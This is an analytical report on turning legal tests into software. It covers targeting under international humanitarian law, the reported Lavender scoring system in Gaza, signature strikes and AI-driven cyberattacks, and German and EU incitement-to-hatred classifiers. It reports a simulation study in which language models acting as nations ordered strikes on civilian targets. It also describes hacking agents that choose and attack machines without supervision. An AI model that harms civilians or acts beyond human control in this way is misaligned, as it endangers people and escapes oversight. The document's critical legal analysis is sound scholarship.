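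Israel's stated position does not settle the choice between the tests. In a 2006 judgment that Melzer quotes, Israel's High Court treated members of independent Palestinian armed groups as civilians, but held that someone who has made such an organisation their "home" and commits a chain of attacks loses protection for the whole chain, including the rests in between. In a 2024 reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said that a person identified as a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, is a lawful target, but did not explain what makes someone a member.

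### Hors de combat

Under all of these tests, a lawful target gains protection once they are *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". Additional Protocol I uses this term for people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions also protects fighters who are hors de combat in wars with armed groups.

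The exception depends on a person's condition and intent, so membership records cannot show whether it applies. A wounded soldier who keeps firing is still a lawful target, and so is one who retreats without surrendering. A fighter who is resting, even asleep at home, is also a lawful target in principle, although the attacker must still consider the expected harm to the family. Someone can raise a white flag or lose consciousness within seconds, and records of past phone calls will not show this, so a person or sensor has to observe them at the time of the attack.

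### What intelligence officers said about Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, is the most detailed public account of software that scores people as possible targets. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such tools during the war in Gaza.

According to the officers, the army used to reserve the term "human target" for senior commanders, and analysts built a file on each one. After the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. Its junior fighters are lawful targets under both the ICRC and the US test, so the army did not misjudge who is a fighter by extending the term to them. But the change created a list of tens of thousands of people, many of whom Israel had not been tracking, and analysts could not build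 a file on each.

The army used Lavender to fill the gap. It had trained the system on data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Lavender then gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. In a 2023 presentation, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using "positive unlabeled learning" in a tool that Human Rights Watch (2024) believes was Lavender or one built on the same technology. In this method, the training data contains some confirmed members and many people whose status is unknown.

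This method suits problems with known members but no confirmed civilians. But a high-scoring unlabelled person could be an undiscovered member or a civilian who resembles one, and the training data cannot show which. Measuring the error rate requires investigating a sample of these people by other means.

The best-known examples of features come from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 that describes a "target machine". They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. The book does not name Lavender, and its machine would use hundreds or thousands of features, some of them found automatically, so the claim that Lavender used these three is an inference.

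About two weeks into the war, Abraham reports, officers checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each junior target and checking only that the person was a man, often by listening to a voice. Because neither group's military wing included women, the army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake. This check could not detect a civilian man whom Lavender had wrongly selected.

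The army reportedly lowered the score threshold for attacking people on days when it ran short of targets. At its peak the list contained about 37,000 people. We cannot infer from the sample that 10% of them, or 3,700 people, were listed by mistake, because nobody has published the threshold that applied to the sample, and a lower threshold would normally bring in a larger share of mistakes.

It is also unclear what the officers counted as correct. Abraham describes the 90% in one passage as accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas, but in another he describes the remaining 10% as people outside its military wing. The difference matters legally. Suppose 90 of 100 people on a list are affiliated with Hamas, but 15 of those 90 are police officers, clerks or recruiters with no combat function. The list would be 90% accurate as a record of affiliation but only 75% accurate under the ICRC's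 test.

The officers said that Lavender flagged police and civil defence workers, along with militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. Some of these errors may have come from the training data. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the training examples. The model would have learned to associate these workers' communication patterns with militancy.

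A second tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted the army when they entered their family homes. The army often bombed them there at night. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that sends location alerts of this kind, but could not confirm other technical details. It also warned that phone location data is too inaccurate to show that a particular person is in a particular place. People in Gaza often swapped or lent phones, and one officer said the army would bomb a man carrying a target's phone, along with his family.

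Some of the officers defended the system. One considered a statistical mechanism more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that there is no time in a war to investigate every junior fighter, and accepted that the army would sometimes attack the wrong person. The first argument would be strong if Lavender made fewer mistakes than angry soldiers, but the reported sample did not compare their error rates.

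### What Israel disputes

The IDF rejects the central claims. In its reply to the Guardian, it denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. Its longer statement, published in 2024 and last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The IDF says that inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for an attack. It says a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised officer must approve the identification, and a commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected civilian harm in that case. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports the same position in response to the film *NAZA*.

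Much of the IDF's statement describes what its regulations require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be accurate if units broke the regulations. The IDF's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept, because the Unit 8200 presentation described using machine learning "for finding new terrorists" and applying a threshold to ranked results. The IDF could be right about Lavender only if the presentation was about a different tool. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

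Nobody outside the Israeli military has been able to inspect the system. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that the reported claims cannot be fully verified without access to it. The Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation, because it drew on the same six officers, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*. The actual features, the thresholds, the error rate in practice and the number of strikes that began with a Lavender score remain unknown. Wolf therefore uses the reports as an illustration without assuming they are true.

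Reports from late 2026 deal mostly with the scale of AI targeting. In *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) reviewed six conflicts for the Norwegian Refugee Council, including those in Gaza, Lebanon, Iran and Ukraine. They concluded that AI helps armies generate targets faster than people can validate them. This finding concerns target generation in general and does not show that other armies score individuals as Lavender reportedly did. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that the technology also made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. If the officers' account is right, the scores could have had this effect, since each strike would have had a named target with a score.

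### Which legal elements the features covered

Assuming the reports are accurate and Lavender resembled the machine in the book, each feature can be compared with the part of the legal test it was a proxy for.

| Reported feature or check | What it stood in for | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to known members | Membership of the military wing | The examples reportedly included civil defence workers |
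| Chat group shared with a militant | Ties to the group | Relatives and colleagues have such ties too |
| Frequent changes of phone or address | Evading surveillance | Civilians do the same in wartime |
| Male voice | Membership of the military wing | It cannot separate fighters from civilian men |
| Phone location | The target's identity and whereabouts | Someone else may have the phone |

None of these features determines membership under the ICRC's test. Sharing a chat group with members is the closest to the "abstract affiliation" that the ICRC rules out as a basis for membership. It fits the US test better, since contact with members may suggest that a person is integrated into the group. Even under that test, it is weaker evidence than staying in a safe house, because armed groups keep outsiders away from their safe houses but may share a chat group with neighbours or cousins.

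No reported feature directly indicated whether a person had a combat function, whether that function was continuous or whether the person had since left the group. The book mentions "battlefield information" as a data source, which might reveal who had fought, but whether or how Lavender used it is not public. One officer asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who used to belong to it, is a Hamas operative. The ICRC and US tests differ on these questions. Lavender could not be used to settle them, because the choice of training examples had already determined who counted as a member.

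The changing threshold also mixed up a question of evidence with a question of law. Lowering a threshold should mean accepting weaker evidence that someone is a fighter. But the senior officer who described the practice said that the number of targets depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is", and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence workers. Whether a police officer can be a member at all is a question of law. A single score from 1 to 100 does not show whether the required evidence or the definition has changed.

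In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target legally and identifying the actual person or object about to be attacked. Sari is writing about weapons that select targets themselves, but the same duty applies when software only advises. He argues that the duty continues until the attacker has identified the particular target, so putting a name on a list cannot complete it. A man whom Lavender scored correctly in October might have left Hamas by December, or might have been lying unconscious from an earlier strike when his phone triggered the alert. Nothing in the reports suggests that either fact would have changed his score.

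## Direct participation in hostilities

Civilians who belong to no army or armed group can still become lawful targets through what they do. Additional Protocol I protects them "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and Additional Protocol II, which covers wars within a state, repeats the phrase. This exception depends on conduct and applies only while the conduct lasts, whereas membership of an armed group can last for years. To encode the exception, an army has to establish what someone is doing, how it relates to the fighting and when it stops.

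While a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, the enemy may attack them and, as the ICRC notes, need not count them as a civilian when weighing the harm a nearby attack might do. If captured, they can also face trial, because civilians lack the combatant's right to fight. Losing protection is not a punishment, however. Civilian guards who execute prisoners, for example, commit a war crime, but in the ICRC's view they are not taking a direct part in hostilities, because the killing is not part of the fighting between the two sides.

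Neither treaty defines a "direct part". The ICRC's 2009 guidance requires three elements, while the United States prefers to weigh a list of considerations.

### Threshold of harm

Under the first element, an act must be likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity or, failing that, to kill or injure people, or destroy things, that the law protects from attack. Military harm can be small and need not involve bloodshed. According to the ICRC, tapping the enemy high command's telephones is enough, and so is clearing mines the enemy has laid. Refusing to act as an informer is not enough, because it only withholds help. Nor is cutting off a town's electricity, unless that has military effects.

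Because likely harm is enough, an attack that fails still counts as direct participation, and a record of what happened does not settle whether an act qualifies. Likely harm is easy to judge when a camera shows a man aiming a rocket launcher at a tank. It is much harder to judge when the camera shows someone digging beside a road, who may be planting a mine or removing an enemy mine, both of which count, or mending a drain, which does not. Digging is therefore only a proxy feature, and a classifier would have to detect the mine to get close to the legally determinative fact.

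### Direct causation

The second element excludes most of the war economy. The ICRC requires that the act cause the harm in one causal step, or be an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that causes it. Coordinated operations are included because much modern fighting is teamwork. In a drone strike, one person may mark the target while others relay orders or control the missile. All of them take a direct part, even though few would cause any harm alone.

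An act can be indispensable to the harm without being direct participation. An army cannot fight without food, but civilians who supply the food only maintain the army's capacity to fight. One of several lookouts at an ambush does participate directly, even if the ambush would have succeeded without them. Directness also does not depend on how close the act is to the harm in time or place. Someone who sets a timed bomb directly causes the explosion hours later, while someone who cooks for fighters at the front line does not directly cause the harm those fighters do.

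The standard example is a civilian driving an ammunition truck. A driver who takes shells to an active firing position almost certainly participates directly in hostilities. Driving those shells from a factory to a port, on their way to a storehouse, is too remote from any later harm to count. The enemy may still destroy the truck, which is a military objective, but has to count the driver's probable death as civilian harm. Sensors can help distinguish the two cases, since an army may know where the firing positions are and can track the truck's direction, but it also needs to know what the truck is carrying.

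Bomb makers are harder to classify. The ICRC treats assembling a bomb and storing it in a workshop as indirect participation, and planting it as direct. However, preparing a weapon for a specific attack counts as part of that attack, so a man wiring a device participates directly if it is meant for tomorrow's convoy but not if it is meant for storage. Video of the workshop would look the same in both cases, though an intercepted message might reveal the plan. The experts the ICRC consulted agreed that workers in an ammunition factory keep their protection, but they were divided about people who build improvised bombs.

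### Belligerent nexus

The third element, belligerent nexus, is that the act must be specifically designed to support one side by harming the other. A civilian who shoots at enemy soldiers who have come to loot the family home meets the first two elements, because the shots are likely to injure the soldiers and would do so in one causal step. The third is missing because the civilian is defending the home, not helping a side win the war. The ICRC points out that any other result would be absurd, since the soldiers' unlawful attack would make it lawful to kill anyone who resisted it.

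"Designed" refers to the purpose of the act, not to the state of mind of everyone involved. The experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers cannot reliably work out a civilian's motives in a split second. Children, and adults whom fighters have forced to help, can therefore lose protection, but a driver who does not know that the truck contains a bomb stays protected. The practical question is whether the conduct, in its circumstances, can reasonably be perceived as designed to support one side by harming the other. In case of doubt, the ICRC presumes protection.

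This test seems promising for software because it relies on observable facts rather than a person's state of mind. But it is hard to apply because so many facts count as circumstances. A crowd of refugees can block a road as thoroughly as villagers trying to delay an army while rebels escape, and the two crowds may look alike from the air. Footage of the householder shows a man firing at soldiers from a window. His shooting is self-defence because of the looting, but that may have begun out of view, and the soldiers have every reason to leave it out of their report.

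The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) reproduces a card that American soldiers carried in Iraq in 2003, which describes a similar problem. A unit comes under fire and notices a young civilian woman who appears to be pointing to where its troops are hiding. The enemy then fires at those places, "based on her actions", and the card's answer is to shoot her. The card states that her pointing led to the enemy's fire, but a soldier or a program would have to infer this from the order of events. People also point at soldiers for other reasons, such as to warn their children.

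### The United States approach

The United States accepts the principle behind the treaty rule, but not the treaty's wording as binding custom, and it rejects significant parts of the ICRC's guidance. Under the manual, direct participation includes at least acts that are by nature and purpose intended to cause the enemy actual harm. It also includes acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations.

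The considerations that may matter are how much harm the act does, how closely it is connected to the fighting, its specific purpose, its military value, and whether armed forces traditionally do that kind of work. The manual neither ranks them nor requires all of them, and under it training or logistical support may count in one context but not in another. *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced a third update with a fuller discussion of how to decide who is a lawful target. The 2023 text that Hathaway and colleagues quote keeps the same basic definition.

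Krebsbach (2017), a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, argues for this approach in *Totality of the Circumstances*. Krebsbach would ask whether a person's role or actions match what is ordinarily expected of a member of a state's armed forces, and shares the critics' complaint that the ICRC's test protects rebels who do the same jobs as soldiers. The complaint is persuasive for someone who repairs rocket launchers between battles. But armies also employ cooks and clerks, so a comparison with soldiers could cover almost any kind of help, and Krebsbach asks how broadly the word "sustain" can be read. However, the manual generally excludes buying war bonds, ordinary policing, independent journalism, medical care and work in a munitions factory far from the fighting.

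The table applies both approaches to the main examples. The entries in the last column are interpretations of the manual's lists, which do not settle every case.

| Civilian | Harm | Direct causation | Nexus | US approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives ammunition to a firing position | Yes | Yes | Yes | Participates |
| Drives ammunition from factory to port | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on context |
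| Acts as lookout at an ambush | Yes | Yes | Yes | Participates |
| Builds bombs for no particular attack | Yes | No | Yes | Participates if close in time or place to their use |
| Shoots at soldiers looting the home | Yes | Yes | No | Purpose counts against participation |
| Farms by day, joins attacks at night | Yes | Yes | Yes | Participates, perhaps between attacks too |
| Reports a drone through a phone app | Yes | Probably | Probably | Participates |

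These approaches would lead to different software. The ICRC's test is a series of yes-or-no questions, and one "no" ends the inquiry. The American considerations are more like the features in the park camera's score, which need weights and a threshold. The manual gives neither, so a developer would have to choose them or infer them from commanders' past decisions.

A weighted score also lets a strong feature make up for a weak one. The manual quotes a 1989 army legal memorandum arguing that civilian scientists on the American atomic bomb project had been lawful targets because their work was so important. Their research was many steps away from any explosion. The ICRC's experts generally thought weapons scientists were protected, although some doubted this for extreme cases such as nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War.

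A newer example is ePPO, a phone app that lets Ukrainians report a missile or drone by pointing their phone at it and pressing a red button. The app works out the object's position and course from the phone's GPS and compass, and air defence stations receive the report within two to seven seconds. According to Hathaway and colleagues, such reports first helped to bring down a missile in October 2022. The report resembles a spotter's, which the ICRC would treat as an integral part of the operation. The American manual lists membership of a "ground observer corps", volunteers who watch the sky for enemy aircraft, as an example of direct participation.

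A user who reports a missile heading for a block of flats may be defending others against an unlawful attack, and such defence has no belligerent nexus. But someone on the ground usually cannot tell whether a missile is heading for flats or a barracks. Hathaway and colleagues warn that lawyers' broad readings of the rule, developed after 2001 with roadside bombs in mind, could now turn immense numbers of app users, volunteer hackers and donors into targets.

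### How long participation lasts

People who agree that an act counts as direct participation may still disagree about when it begins and ends. On the ICRC's view, a civilian who plants a roadside bomb is participating during the journey there and back, and stops once they have physically separated from the operation, for example by hiding the equipment and returning to other work. Hathaway and colleagues read this narrow view as excluding the time spent planning the attack and acquiring materials. The ICRC's guidance is slightly wider than that, since it includes preparing weapons for a specific attack. On the broad view, participation can start with the first planning and continue while the bomber evades capture, so it can last weeks rather than a few hours.

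Repeated participation causes the sharpest dispute. For the ICRC, a farmer who sometimes fights at night loses protection each time he attacks and regains it afterwards. Critics call this a revolving door. The military lawyer Kenneth Watkin, whom the manual quotes, compares it to a carnival shooting gallery in which soldiers must wait for an opponent to pop out from behind a door. The United States holds that someone engaged in a pattern of attacks remains a lawful target between them, because otherwise the farmer would be safer than a lawful soldier, who may be attacked even while asleep.

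The ICRC accepts much of this reasoning for people who have joined an armed group with a continuous combat function. They remain targets between attacks, so that groups cannot operate as farmers by day and fighters by night. The disagreement is therefore about people who fight repeatedly without such a role. The ICRC's main argument is that soldiers cannot reliably tell whether a person now ploughing a field fought last week and intends to fight again, so attacks based on that belief would kill civilians by mistake. Israel's High Court took a position in between, because its ruling on chains of attacks also protects someone who took part only sporadically and then withdrew.

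If phone records accurately predicted next week's attackers, soldiers would no longer be guessing, which could weaken the practical argument. The result under the ICRC's test would stay the same, because the test requires a specific hostile act and a prediction doesn't meet that requirement. Predictions matter more under the American approach, where a civilian who took part once regains protection if the participation "will not be repeated", so somebody has to judge what the person will do next.

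The two sides also disagree about how participation ends. On the narrow view, stopping is enough. The Department of Defense requires a good-faith assessment of whether the person has stopped permanently, and on the broad view, a person who has carried out a pattern of attacks is expected to give some visible sign of having stopped. In an example from Hathaway and colleagues, a village lookout who wants to quit runs the same risk of revenge as a fighter who renounces the group. A hacker can delete the attack software, but the enemy would not see it happen.

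### Labels that outlast the conduct

This makes "participant" a difficult value to store in a database. Suppose a farmer acts as a lookout for two hours on each of three nights in a 30-day month. On the ICRC's view, the farmer lacks protection for about six of the month's 720 hours, or less than 1%. A database entry without an end time would be wrong for the other 99%. On the American view, the three nights may amount to a pattern, so the same entry could stay correct for weeks, until the farmer stops participating permanently.

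Adding a date to the entry helps only a little. Participation ends with an act, such as hiding the rifle and going home, so no fixed expiry time will be right for everyone. A system could require a fresh observation before each attack, but it would have to show hostile conduct. Confirming that the farmer is at home would show only that the army has found the right person.

Digital records make this mistake more tempting because they are precise. A log from an app such as ePPO could show which phone reported which missile, and when. This is much better evidence of the act than anything Lavender reportedly used, but the act is over by the time an enemy obtains the log. Hathaway and colleagues recount that Russian troops in the Ukrainian village of Motyzhyn executed Hennadiy Merchynskyi after finding pictures of their tanks on his phone. The pictures could show, at most, what he was doing when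 he took them, and killing someone in custody is a crime whatever he has done.

### Signature strikes

Before the current software existed, the United States carried out drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen against unidentified people and groups whose behaviour fitted a profile of militants. These became known as signature strikes. Lavender, by contrast, reportedly started with a named person and estimated whether that person was a militant.

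The law does not require soldiers to know a target's name. A soldier who sees a stranger planting a bomb may shoot, because the act removes the stranger's protection. A signature that consists of such an act is therefore legally sound if the observation is right, and it avoids the problem of the outdated label. Other signatures are only proxies. The American manual's signs of membership in an armed group include travelling along the group's secret routes, or with its members in remote places. These may be good evidence about someone whose history an army knows, but a drone operator may be unable to distinguish a member from a smuggler using the same route or a relative getting a lift.

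Such a profile can also fail to show which of the two legal grounds for attack applies. Men who carry rifles and travel in convoy might be members of an armed group, whom an army may attack at any time, or civilians on their way to an attack, whom it may attack only while they are participating. They might also be wedding guests in a region where many men own rifles. An analyst who concludes only that they "look like militants" has not chosen a legal ground and so does not know which facts to check. Mistakes are hard to count because someone must first identify the dead.

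### Cyberattacks that software carries out

The causation test assumes that people make the important decisions. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) examines what happens when software makes them. It describes three attacks by a civilian hacker and assumes that each meets the tests for harm and belligerent nexus.

In the first case, the hacker uses a language model to help write an attack script, then chooses the target and launches the attack, which is one causal step. In the second, an AI agent proposes each step of a break-in and the hacker approves it, so a human still makes the decisions. In the third, the hacker tells a team of agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a company that handles Russian military logistics, then leaves them to run unsupervised. Over hours or days, the agents choose which machines to attack, write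 the code and adapt to the defences. The paper cites no documented case of civilians doing this in the war in Ukraine, but researchers have demonstrated such systems.

Saito and colleagues argue that the third attack meets neither test for direct causation. A landmine also acts after its user has left, but it carries out a choice its user built in. The agents make their choices later, so the harm is many steps from the launch. The attack is also not part of a coordinated operation in the ICRC's sense, because no other human takes part and its details did not exist when the hacker launched it. By default the hacker would count as an indirect participant, like a weapons researcher or a financier. Saito and colleagues think this result goes against the rule's purpose, since the hacker has deliberately attacked a military target.

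The gap may be narrower than they suggest. They drew the distinction between choices built in beforehand and choices made later themselves, and they acknowledge that the ICRC does not sort its examples that way. The ICRC already counts computer network attacks as direct participation, however remote in time or place. A lawyer could treat launching the agents as the attack and the agents as the weapon. Unlike researchers and financiers, who leave the decision to attack to somebody else, this hacker has already made it. It would be even easier to classify the hacker as a direct participant under the American approach, since the hacker's purpose and the expected harm both point towards participation.

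They also argue that the time limit stops working, because the hacker does nothing while the agents run. But in the ICRC's view, a civilian who lays a mine regains protection after returning home, even if the mine explodes a week later. By the same reasoning, the hacker would participate while setting up and launching the agents and regain protection afterwards. The enemy would rarely have time to respond with force, but the same is true of a mine-layer who gets home unseen.

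The paper's five-level scale of how much the human specified at launch is more useful for encoding. At level 1, the hacker names the machine, the method and the time. At level 3, the hacker names the machine and leaves the method to the software. At level 5, the hacker gives only an objective, such as disrupting a logistics network's fuel distribution. Saito and colleagues find the first two levels easy to classify and the next two debatable, and they think the ICRC's test fails at the fifth.

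They found that existing tools for governing AI record things like what a model can do or who has access to it, but not how much the human specified. Companies that host AI agents could log this, but hackers who run agents on their own computers would leave no such log, and others could disguise their instructions. Even if a log were accurate, the hosting company would have it. The army deciding whether it may attack the hacker sees only the traffic reaching its network, which could look the same at level 1 and level 5.

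### Language models choosing targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how language models behave when they choose targets themselves. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, all now old, acted as nations in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. They selected military actions from a list over several turns. Drinkall counted strikes on civilian and dual-use objects and scored each action for expected civilian casualties.

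All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 ordered 0.90. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a test that stopped after the first few decisions would have understated the harm the models' decisions caused.

These figures concern choosing targets from a list, and a lawyer could classify most of those targets at a glance. They do not show whether a model can distinguish civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities from those who are not. Testing this would require pairs of cases that differ in one legally decisive fact, such as two identical trucks carrying ammunition, one to a gun battery and the other to a port. A model that gave both drivers the same label would be relying on the cargo and missing the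 legal distinction, even if it did well on a list of targets.

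## Incitement to hatred in criminal law

"Hate speech" is mostly not a legal term. Criminal codes punish narrower acts, such as inciting hatred or violence against certain groups, and a post can be hateful in the ordinary sense without being a crime. A system that searches for offensive language therefore risks applying the legal category too broadly, as does a system that treats everyone who transports ammunition as a participant in hostilities.

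### What the law punishes

The common European standard is the Framework Decision of 2008, which requires European Union member states to make certain racist and xenophobic conduct a crime. It covers "publicly inciting to violence or hatred" against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin, or against a member of such a group. The speaker must act intentionally. The list leaves out women, gay people and political opponents. According to *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022), which turns the Framework Decision into a labelling scheme, the list also leaves out "foreigners" and "refugees" if a post does not specify their origin.

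The Framework Decision sets a minimum, so states may protect more groups. They may also choose to punish only conduct that is likely to disturb public order, or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. The same post can therefore be a crime in one member state and lawful in another, even though both comply with EU law.

The text does not define incitement to hatred and leaves that to national courts. German courts require that the conduct be capable of creating or intensifying emotional hostility towards the group, and that the speaker intend this effect. Expressing rejection or contempt is not enough, and courts must also weigh the speaker's freedom of expression.

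Section 130(1) of Germany's Criminal Code punishes inciting hatred, or calling for violent or arbitrary measures, with three months to five years in prison. It protects "sections of the population" as well as national, racial, religious and ethnic groups, so it can cover refugees. The act must also be suited to disturbing the public peace.

The requirement that a post be suited to disturbing the public peace can decide a case. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) discusses a post that used a slang insult for ethnic Germans and called for their extermination. The post calls for violence against a national group, but von Cossel concludes that it is not punishable under this provision because the majority population does not face a realistic threat of exclusion, and the post is therefore not suited to disturbing the public peace. Almost the same words aimed at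 a small minority could have led to a different result.

United States law, by contrast, has no general offence of inciting hatred, and the First Amendment protects most expressions of it. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a rally. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Threats fall under a separate rule. A post comparing a religious minority to vermin, which may be a crime in Germany, is normally protected in the United States. A classifier for incitement under American law would have to predict what the audience is about to do, and a list of protected groups would help little with that.

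### The Rabat factors

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. In 2012, experts convened by the UN human rights office adopted the Rabat Plan of Action, a non-binding document that proposes six factors for deciding whether speech is serious enough to be a crime.

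| Factor | What a court considers | Can it be read from the post? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The social and political situation at the time | No |
| Speaker | The speaker's standing with the audience | Rarely |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite, since recklessness is not enough | Partly |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative the words are, and their style | Yes |
| Extent | How public the speech was and how many people it reached | No |
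| Likelihood | How probable and how imminent the harm was | No |

Content and form are the only factors that a reader can judge mainly from the post itself. Intent is sometimes clear from the wording, but the same words may be sincere or sarcastic. A platform can add some of the missing information, such as how many people saw a post and what else the account has published. It has less information about whether a town is calm or close to a riot. Research datasets usually contain only the text, so annotators must ignore or imagine the other factors.

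### A decision tree for laypeople

Zufall and colleagues wanted to find out whether people without legal training could label posts by the legal test. They reduced the Framework Decision to three main questions:

1. Does the post refer to a group of people, or to someone as a member of a group?
2. Is the group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin?
3. Does the post incite hatred or violence against it?

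A post is punishable only if all three answers are yes. The researchers left out the optional conditions about public order and threatening language because few states use them. The tree can therefore label a post punishable even if it would not be punishable under German law, which has a requirement about the public peace.

The first test of the approach used 156 invented posts and involved public prosecutors from a German cybercrime centre. The posts were invented because prosecutors who saw a real crime would have had to open an investigation. The prosecutors relied on their training, without a decision tree. One group of laypeople received only the text of section 130, and another answered a series of simpler questions.

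The laypeople who had only the statute agreed very poorly with each other, while the prosecutors agreed closely. Laypeople who used the questions agreed more with each other and with the prosecutors. Part of a prosecutor's expertise is evidently knowing which questions to ask, and laypeople can learn that from a labelling manual. But the prosecutors all came from one centre, so their agreement may partly reflect that centre's practice.

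The full dataset contained 1,000 German posts, and very few were punishable, even among posts that someone had already singled out as offensive.

| Source | Posts | Punishable |
|---|---|---|
| Invented by volunteers | 157 | 13.5% |
| Collected by an anti-hate-speech initiative | 88 | 10.2% |
| Found by searching for posts in court decisions | 80 | 6.2% |
| Tweets an earlier dataset classed as abuse or insult | 425 | 0.9% |
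| Other tweets on similar topics | 250 | 0.0% |

The nine volunteers had seen real examples and were trying to write incitement to hatred, yet only about one in seven of their posts met the legal test. The ordinary idea of incitement seems to be much wider than the legal one. The figure for abusive tweets matters more for software, because many classifiers are trained on such labels. If the police had treated all 425 abusive tweets as punishable, about 421 would have been false positives.

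### Where the labellers disagreed

Two paid laypeople labelled the full dataset, and a qualified lawyer labelled 101 of the posts using the same tree. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair.

| Label | Both laypeople | First layperson and lawyer | Second layperson and lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any target group | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Any targeting conduct | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Inciting violence | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
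| Inciting hatred | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Punishable | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts (the group and the conduct) but disagree on how to interpret them. If so, the work can be conveniently divided, with software finding the facts and lawyers interpreting them.

The figures do not support such a clean division. The label for whether a post was punishable followed automatically from the answers about group and conduct, so any disagreement about it must have come from those answers.

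Some of the drop in kappa comes from combining two answers into one label. Suppose two people each say that 300 of 1,000 posts attack a protected group and that 150 contain incitement, with a kappa of 0.6 on both questions, and that a post is punishable only if it does both. If the two questions are independent, each person will label 45 posts punishable, but they will agree on only about 21 of them. Kappa falls to 0.45, although neither person has made any further judgment.

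Applying the conduct label itself requires interpretation. An annotator can usually recognise a call to burn down a building by understanding the sentence, but to label a post as inciting hatred, they have to decide whether it goes beyond contempt, which is partly a value judgement. In the study by Zufall and colleagues, annotators' agreement was moderate to good on violence and poor on hatred. The contrast is suggestive, but the evidence is weak because only 14 posts ended up labelled as inciting hatred, and a few disagreements about such a rare label can change kappa a great deal.

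Splitting the legal test into elements showed where most of the labellers' disagreement might be, though it did not remove the disagreement. A single "punishable" label would not have shown this. An organisation that knows its labellers disagree about hatred can give them better guidance on that element or send those posts to a lawyer.

### Direct and split classifiers

The same team trained classifiers on the posts after a legal expert had settled the labellers' disagreements. They used a German version of BERT, a small language model from an earlier generation. One classifier predicted the "punishable" label directly. The alternative approach used a separate classifier for each element and combined their outputs with the decision tree.

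| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Split, combined by the tree | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Random guessing | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

Only 40 posts were punishable. The direct classifier found about 11 of them and wrongly flagged about 5 others. The split version found about 17 but wrongly flagged roughly 25 others. Its F1 was higher, but not by enough to settle which is better, and a prosecutor who wanted few false accusations would prefer the direct classifier.

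The element classifiers did well at recognising groups (F1 of 0.83) and incitement to violence (0.72). The hatred classifier almost completely failed (0.11), but it had hardly any training examples. The direct classifier's mistakes included flagging a post that repeated a demand for deportation without naming anybody. It also wrongly flagged a call for violence against gay men, whom the Framework Decision does not list, and missed an antisemitic football chant that alluded to Auschwitz without naming Jews.

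If each element of the offence is labelled separately, a reviewer can see which one caused a mistake. A country that protects gay people could also add them to the list of protected groups without relabelling every post. Irony is a problem with or without separate labels. Zufall and colleagues suggest labelling ironic posts as not punishable, on the principle that doubt favours the accused.

### Three experts and three national laws

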